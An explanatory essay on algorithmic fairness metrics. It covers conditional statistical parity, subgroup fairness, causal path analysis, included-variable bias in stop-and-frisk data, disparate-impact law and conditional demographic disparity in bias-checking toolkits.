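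*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives further grounds for caution about tests of this kind. With a few discrete strata, an auditor can run an ordinary test in each one. With a continuous attribute, each exact value usually occurs only once, so the auditor has to assume that people with nearby values are comparable. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that this assumption is unavoidable, because a test that limits false alarms for every possible continuous distribution can't detect real dependence more often than its permitted false-alarm rate. For example, if two quantities both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third, the third fully explains the relation between them, but an auditor wouldn't think to check that digit.

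According to He and colleagues, the failures that occur in practice have a more ordinary cause. If the test's two predictions are wrong in the same places, the remainders will be related even when the quantities themselves are not. In two simulated settings with no real dependence, the test raised a false alarm 21% and 10% of the time, compared with the 5% auditors usually aim for. In another simulation, training the predictions on 1,000 records instead of 200 reduced false alarms to an acceptable rate.

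Choosing a kernel width raises the same problem as choosing the size of strata. A wide kernel averages together gaps in opposite directions, and a narrow one leaves too few people to measure any gap reliably. The insurers' tiny p-values are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, although two insurers passed, which suggests that the test doesn't always find a disparity.

Building a model that satisfies conditional parity raises the same problem, since a separate model for each stratum would have too little data. Xu, Cui and colleagues instead train one model against an adversary in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020). The model compresses each record into a new description and predicts the outcome from it. The adversary is a second model, trained to predict the person's group from this description and the legitimate attributes. If the adversary does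 no better with the description than with the legitimate attributes alone, the first model's predictions satisfy conditional parity.

The method weights each person by the share of the other group among people with the same legitimate attributes. If 80 men and 20 women have the same attributes, each man gets a weight of 0.2 and each woman a weight of 0.8, so both sexes have a total weight of 16. People whose attributes are shared only by their own sex get a weight of zero. For continuous attributes, a regression can estimate these shares from people with similar attributes.

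Xu and colleagues compared their method with an existing one that they had adapted to the task. Their method produced smaller average gaps on the Adult income data, with 14 occupations as strata, and on Dutch census data, with seven levels of education. On the COMPAS data, with only two strata, it produced similar gaps but lost less accuracy. The advantage was clearest with the most strata. But the Adult training data have more than 2,000 people per occupation on average, so the experiments don't test the method on the sparse or continuous attributes for which it was designed.

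Vologdin and colleagues (2026) face an additional obstacle because they want to measure unfairness in databases protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results. One of their measures estimates how many records someone would have to add or delete to make the decision independent of group within every stratum. Another adds up the contributions of the records that depart most from independence, and its guarantees assume that every value of the legitimate attributes occurs more than once. They report that this was true of all their real datasets, but it is the first assumption to fail as strata become finer. Their measures also describe the records in a database, not the process that produced them, so an auditor can't use them to determine whether a gap in a small stratum arose by chance.

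### Subgroups in place of strata

The subgroup fairness of Kearns and colleagues is a different answer to subset targeting, and it catches the firm that interviews only the Black women and white men among its 400 applicants. An auditor could also catch this firm with conditional parity, by comparing the races within each sex and the sexes within each race. Together, the two requirements force the interview rates of all four groups to be equal. Either one alone would allow differences based on the attribute it conditions on, sex or race, as if that attribute were a legitimate reason for them.

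Subgroup fairness avoids the problem of sparse strata by tolerating large gaps in small groups. The definition in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* is

α × β ≤ γ

where α is the subgroup's share of the population, β is the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. For the Black women among the 400 applicants, α is 0.25 and β is 0.5, which gives 0.125, a violation under any reasonable tolerance. People with AIDS make up only 0.0005 of the population in the advertising example. Even though the advertiser selects all of them and only 5% of the population, the product is less than 0.0005. Listing AIDS as a protected attribute would therefore not help them unless γ were extremely small, and estimating such small quantities would take a great deal of data.

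Kearns and colleagues also have to limit which subgroups count, because any rule that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of everyone it got wrong. Their subgroups depend only on protected attributes, so the auditor does not need to know what other attributes the decision-maker uses. In an experiment on data about crime in American communities, they trained a model that roughly equalised false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes and still made useful predictions.

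That experiment combines their approach with conditioning, because equal false positive rates are parity among people whose actual outcome is negative. The same combination for positive outcomes would help in the interview example, where under equalized odds alone, the firm could leave out the ten qualified women in group B. Those women make up 5% of all applicants, and their interview rate is 67 points below the rate for all qualified applicants. Multiplying that share by that gap gives about 0.03, so an auditor with a tolerance of 0.01 would detect the violation, provided that someone other than the firm had established who was qualified.

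## Which attributes may count as legitimate

Conditional statistical parity allows a gap between groups if a legitimate attribute accounts for it, so whoever chooses the legitimate attributes largely decides whether the gap counts as unfair. Žliobaitė and colleagues met this problem when they tested possible explanations for the income gap between men and women in the Adult data. The attribute "relationship", which records a person's place in the household, explained a large part of the gap, but two of its values, "husband" and "wife", also reveal the person's sex.

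A stratum of husbands or of wives contains only one sex, so it does not allow a comparison between the sexes. Marital status does not reveal sex, but it also accounted for much of the gap, and it is hard to see why being married should entitle anyone to a higher income.

Žliobaitė and colleagues think that different working hours may be a good reason for different salaries, but that being a "wife" or "husband" may not be, because these words mean nearly the same as the protected attribute. They give no general rule for telling good explanations from bad ones and leave the choice to lawyers and experts. That is reasonable for engineers, but the lawyers and experts still need grounds for their decision.

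### Relevance to the outcome

An attribute might count as legitimate because it helps to predict the outcome. Under Žliobaitė and colleagues' definition, an explanatory attribute must be related to the protected attribute and must also give "objective information" about the outcome. They measure both relations by information gain, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

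Past discrimination can make an attribute predictive. If an employer has paid women less for years, any attribute that reveals sex will predict pay in its records. "Husband" and "wife" therefore pass a test of relevance because they reveal sex, which is also why they are suspect. Relevance is a sensible minimum, since an attribute that predicts nothing can hardly justify a gap between groups, but it can't be enough.

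A stricter version requires the attribute to be relevant to the work itself. According to Žliobaitė and colleagues, the court in the lawsuit over criminal records held that a past conviction was irrelevant to that stage of hiring. The stricter version would exclude "husband", but it needs a measure of good work that discrimination has not affected, and an employer's appraisals may not provide one.

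### Causal paths

Another approach is to ask how the protected attribute became connected with the decision. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For graduate admissions at Berkeley, arrows run from sex to the decision, from sex to the choice of department, and from department to the decision.

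"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" (Kilbertus et al., 2017) defines a variable as "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the causal graph contains a path of arrows from the protected attribute to the decision that doesn't pass through a resolving variable. In the case of university admissions, if an applicant's choice of department is resolving, the path from sex to admission through department is acceptable, and only the direct arrow from sex to admission is a problem.

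The definition takes what Kilbertus and colleagues call a sceptical view, in which every path is suspect until someone justifies it. With no resolving variables, it becomes a causal counterpart of statistical parity. They also describe a benevolent view, which permits every path except those through variables marked as proxies. Suppose a lender marks postcode as a proxy, and living in the north adds ten points to an applicant's credit score. The lender should use postcode to subtract those ten points, because leaving postcode out of the model would not remove them from the score. Race may still affect the score in other ways, which the benevolent view allows.

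Zhang and Bareinboim use the diagrams to split an observed gap into a direct effect, an indirect effect through other attributes, and a spurious part due to common causes. Zhang, Wu and Wu measure the effect along chosen paths, and count an indirect path as discriminatory if it runs through attributes whose use cannot be justified. In Žliobaitė and colleagues' example of a biased university, the direct effect of sex would be the unexplained 10 points of the gap, and the indirect effect through choice of programme would be the explained 12, provided that nothing else influences both programme and admission.

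That proviso often fails. Suppose teachers discourage all but the strongest girls from applying to an engineering department. The department's standard is met by 60% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, and it admits 40% of each. This satisfies conditional parity, but the department may have admitted every qualified man while turning away a third of the qualified women. Comparing people within a department is misleading if the men and women who apply to it differ in other ways that matter.

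A causal test also needs the right diagram, which can't be determined from data alone. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables can detect unresolved discrimination in general, even when the resolving variables are specified. Two causal histories, one with unresolved discrimination and one without, can produce identical records. The proof relies on some influences cancelling exactly, which is usually unlikely, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that it happens naturally when people design predictors. Conditional statistical parity depends only on the joint distribution, so an auditor who finds that it holds still needs to know how the records came about.

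Even a correct diagram doesn't determine which variables are resolving. Someone has to judge that women's choice of department is acceptable, and a critic who blames teachers for that choice will disagree. Kilbertus's thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes "deliberate judgment calls" as central to the method. Drawing the diagram still helps, because people have to state what they disagree about, such as whether teachers influence the choice.

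*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to language models that generate fictional people with attributes such as sex, education and salary. An analyst chooses which effects to remove and can make exceptions for business necessity. The paper criticises filters that simply equalise the groups, because they erase differences due to education that the analyst wanted to keep. Its method follows the analyst's choice more closely than these filters do, but the analyst still has to justify that choice.

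### Responsibility and claims

A moral test asks whether an attribute gives people a better claim to what the decision-maker is handing out. One version, which Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, take from the work of Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, divides attributes into two kinds. Morally decisive factors, such as need, rights or merit, can justify different treatment, while morally arbitrary ones can't. The requirement is

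F(h | s, d) = F(h | s′, d)

where h is the harm or benefit a person receives, d is how deserving they are, s and s′ are two sets of morally arbitrary characteristics, and F is the distribution of benefits. People who are equally deserving must face the same distribution whatever their arbitrary characteristics.

The equation has the same form as conditional parity, with desert defining the strata, but it compares benefits instead of decisions. The difference can matter because a loan helps a borrower who repays it but may ruin one who defaults. If 90% of one group's borrowers repay and only 60% of the other's do, equal lending rates give the two groups very unequal benefits. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, similarly links fairness criteria to philosophical theories to expose the moral choices behind them, and identifies supposedly fair constraints that leave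 some subgroups significantly worse off.

People disagree about which factors can justify unequal outcomes. Women in the Adult dataset worked about six fewer hours a week than men. Someone who thinks that only choices people are responsible for can justify inequality will want to know why. If a woman works fewer hours because nobody else will look after her children, her hours seem a poor justification for her lower income. An employer may answer that it pays for work done, whatever the reason for her hours. Both views can be right, since the employer may owe her only an hourly wage while society owes her affordable childcare.

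An attribute can be legitimate even if people aren't responsible for having it. In Hertweck and colleagues' medical example, babies aren't responsible for the disorder that pollution gave them, but the disorder should determine who gets the therapy. Illness gives a patient a claim to treatment, whereas a prison record that resulted from unjust policing doesn't give anyone a claim to have the person imprisoned again. Zheng and colleagues accordingly hold that the decisive factors depend on the system's purpose and can't be identified from any observed distribution.

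### Controlling for too much or too little

Statisticians must also decide which attributes are legitimate when they test decisions for discrimination. If they leave out an attribute that properly affects the decision, they may report discrimination where there is none or miss some that exists, an error called omitted-variable bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) draws attention to the less familiar opposite error, included-variable bias. It arises when the analysis controls for an attribute that has no proper bearing on the decision, which makes a gap seem to disappear even though the attribute can't justify it.

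A later version of their work, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, illustrates the error with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the case in which the Supreme Court held that a power company's education requirement for promotion was discriminatory. In a simplified model, the company promotes only people with a high-school diploma, and among them a person's chance of promotion equals their percentile of experience. If 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, and experience is the same in both groups, the company promotes 35% of its white employees and 15% of its Black employees.

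An analyst who controls only for experience finds that 20-point gap. If the analyst also controls for the diploma, the gap falls to zero, because Black and white employees with the same diploma status and experience have the same chance. Both results are correct. The zero gap shows that the company did not use race itself, which matters for a claim of disparate treatment. The 20-point gap measures the effect of a requirement that had little to do with the job, which matters for a claim of disparate impact.

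Real attributes rarely divide neatly into relevant and irrelevant. Jung and colleagues point out that even a diploma probably predicts job performance to some extent. They use all the attributes, instead of choosing them one by one, to estimate each person's risk, meaning the chance of the outcome the decision-maker cares about. They then compare people with the same estimated risk. Each attribute counts only as much as it helps to predict the outcome. This amounts to conditional parity with estimated risk as the legitimate attribute.

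Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk anyone they believed to be carrying a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers used about a million stops from 2008 and 2009 to learn which circumstances predicted that a frisk would turn up a weapon, then estimated the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011. The results are in odds, the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk:

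| What the comparison controls for | Odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times |
| Every recorded circumstance | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk | About 2 times |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 times for Black people, 1.6 for Hispanic people |

Controlling for every recorded attribute hides most of the disparity, because officers recorded circumstances such as "furtive movements", which were related to race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. Using no controls also understates the disparity, because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed: an estimated 2.7% had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people. Controlling for a legitimate attribute can therefore widen a measured gap as well as explain it.

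The method still depends on the recorded circumstances, and an officer may have noticed something that he or she didn't record. Jung and colleagues considered an unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the disparity remained. They also built an artificial dataset in which race played no part in the decision to frisk, but officers relied on circumstances that predicted weapons badly. The true disparity at equal risk was 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. Almost none of this disparity appeared when they controlled for every recorded circumstance, while controlling for risk gave nearly the exact figures.

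Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk Black people, but they frisked high-risk Hispanic people less often than high-risk Black people. An average across risk levels hides this reversal. Whether one group fares worse overall depends on how an analyst weights the risk levels, and Jung and colleagues know of no court that has settled how to weight them.

### Prior arrests under unequal policing

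This method suits weapons because a frisk shows fairly reliably whether someone has one. Criminal history is a much harder case because a person's record depends on what the police did as well as on what the person did. Still, a court has good reason to consider it, and the bail study by Corbett-Davies and colleagues used prior convictions as its only legitimate attribute.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and 300 people in each group have committed an offence. Police have arrested a quarter of the offenders in group A and half of those in group B. All these people later come before a court, which detains 60% of those with a prior arrest and 10% of those without. Because the court applies the same rates to both groups, it satisfies conditional parity on prior arrests.

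| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past offenders | 300 | 300 |
| Offenders with a prior arrest | 75 | 150 |
| Share of all members detained | 13.75% | 17.5% |
| Share of past offenders detained | 22.5% | 35% |

People with the same past conduct face different risks of detention, and the audit does not detect this difference. Estimating risk would not help if risk is measured by re-arrest, because the same policing distorts re-arrest rates too.

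Ignoring criminal history has its own drawback, since the court would have to treat a repeat offender like someone who has never broken the law. Ordinary parity would be a better check in this example, because the two groups behave identically. But if 400 people in group B had offended and police had again arrested half of them, the court would detain 20% of group B, 6.25 points more than group A. If police had arrested group B's offenders at group A's lower rate, the court would have detained 15%, so 1.25 points of the gap come from conduct and 5 from policing. Parity conditioned on arrests would allow the whole gap, while ordinary parity would allow none of it.

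The causal test has the same difficulty. An analyst would have to classify prior arrests as either resolving or not, although one path to them runs through conduct and another through policing. The analyst can judge each path separately, but Kilbertus and colleagues call this "tedious in practice", and it requires evidence about offences that never led to an arrest. Victim surveys sometimes provide this evidence for violent crime. Drug possession usually has no victim to survey, so a court has much weaker grounds for treating arrests for it as a measure of conduct.

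### Business necessity and objective justification

Courts have long had to decide which reasons can excuse a gap between groups. Jung and colleagues summarise the three-part test developed under American disparate-impact law, which federal agencies now dispute. The person suing must show that a policy harms a protected group more than others. The defendant must then show that the policy serves a legitimate goal, which in employment means business necessity. If the defendant succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying a workable alternative that harms the group less.

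The European Union's equality directives similarly treat a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage as indirect discrimination unless the rule is objectively justified. To be justified, it must pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Both tests assess a practice in its context, whereas conditional parity relies on a fixed list of attributes and includes no search for alternatives. Suppose that a diploma predicts good work, but a short practical test predicts it equally well and excludes fewer Black applicants. An employer that required the diploma could pass the relevance test and satisfy conditional parity, yet might still lose in court.

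### Conditional demographic disparity

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that European judges interpret equality according to context, so no automatic test of fairness would fit the law. They therefore offer courts a statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a minimum standard for statistical evidence. It is meant to help establish a *prima facie* case, meaning one strong enough to need an answer.

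The statistic compares the make-up of the people who lose out with the make-up of those who benefit. Let D be the protected group's share of refusals and A its share of acceptances. There is demographic disparity if D is greater than A. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some set of attributes R:

D_R > A_R

Žliobaitė and colleagues illustrate this with two universities, one that is unbiased within each of its two programmes and one that favours men by ten percentage points in both.

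| | Women's share of refusals | Women's share of admissions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased university, all applicants | 54.3% | 40.0% | 14.3 points |
| Unbiased university, medicine | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Unbiased university, computer science | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Biased university, all applicants | 57.9% | 31.7% | 26.2 points |
| Biased university, medicine | 81.9% | 70.6% | 11.3 points |
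| Biased university, computer science | 22.8% | 16.3% | 6.5 points |

Without conditioning, both universities show a disparity. Within programmes, only the biased one does.

This statistic and conditional statistical parity always agree on whether a stratum has a gap, because women's share of refusals exceeds their share of admissions exactly when their admission rate is lower than men's. They disagree about its size. If women make up a share w of a stratum, the overall admission rate is r, and the rates for men and women are r_m and r_f, then

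D_R − A_R = w(1 − w)(r_m − r_f) / r(1 − r)

The gap in rates is ten points in both programmes, but the difference in shares is larger in medicine, where admission is rarer. The factor w(1 − w) also makes the statistic small when the protected group is small. If a programme has 20 women among 1,000 applicants and admits 15% of them and 25% of the men, women make up 2.3% of refusals and 1.2% of admissions. The difference is about one point, although a woman's chance of admission is ten points lower than a man's. A court that looked only at the size of the difference could overlook discrimination against a small minority.

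The two measures also have different purposes. Conditional parity is a requirement for a decision rule, with the legitimate attributes settled beforehand. Wachter and colleagues' measure provides evidence for a judge to interpret, and their formula covers "any choice of attributes R". That flexibility is useful in court, but the choice of attributes can also decide the case too early. Under European law, once the claimant has established a *prima facie* case, the defendant has to prove that the rule is justified. If the defendant can persuade the court to condition on that same rule from the start, the disparity may vanish before the defendant has to prove that the rule is necessary. A cautious judge would look at the disparity both with and without the contested attribute.

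Software companies have adopted the measure to check data and models. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, which documents Amazon's bias-checking tool SageMaker Clarify, gives the example of a college where women make up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of accepted ones, a disparity of 14 points. The tool calculates this disparity for each subgroup and averages the results, weighted by subgroup size. At the biased university the average is 8.9 points. Disparities in opposite directions can cancel in this average, as they can in the unexplained difference. AWS has closed Clarify to new customers, but existing customers can still use it.

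AIF360, another toolkit, has a function with the same name but a different formula. It averages disparities across the protected groups and has no input for strata. With two groups, one group's disparity is the negative of the other's, so the result is always zero if the groups are equal in size. It would be zero for the imaginary bank that lends to 65% of group A and 45% of group B. Auditors who report "conditional demographic disparity" should therefore say which formula they used and which attributes it conditions on.

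### Whether the formula can justify its conditions

The problem also arises in text generation. Zheng and colleagues asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual American chief executives and 49.8% of the country's residents. The generated text doesn't show whether an evaluator should take the occupation into account and compare the models with the first figure, or consider only the country and use the second.

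They reject the lower figure for ordinary fiction. The share of women among chief executives results from a combination of upbringing, education, hiring and discrimination, and the number doesn't show which of these influences a story ought to reproduce. They would accept the lower figure if the evaluator had a defensible reason to match the existing workforce, such as in a simulation of the labour market.

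The researchers' measurements depended heavily on the choice of comparison. Across 12 countries and six occupations, they measured how far the characters' race, religion and sexual orientation departed from those of the resident population, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.61. When the researchers compared the same texts with equal shares for every category instead, the scores for individual combinations of country, occupation and attribute changed by about 0.3 on average.

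Zheng and colleagues draw a parallel with conditional parity, where an analyst must decide which variables to condition on and the mathematics does not make that decision "self-justifying". For example, the equation provides no reason to condition on a list of attributes rather than on the true outcome, the choice that produces equalized odds. They don't extend the parallel further because conditional parity concerns decisions about real people who already belong to a group, whereas a language model generates a fictional person and that person's group together.

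The argument is sound, but it doesn't make every choice of attributes equally arbitrary. A work sample can justify a difference in hiring much better than the attribute "husband" can, because an employer can explain how the sample relates to the job. To decide whether prior arrests are a legitimate attribute, a court would need to know how the police made them.
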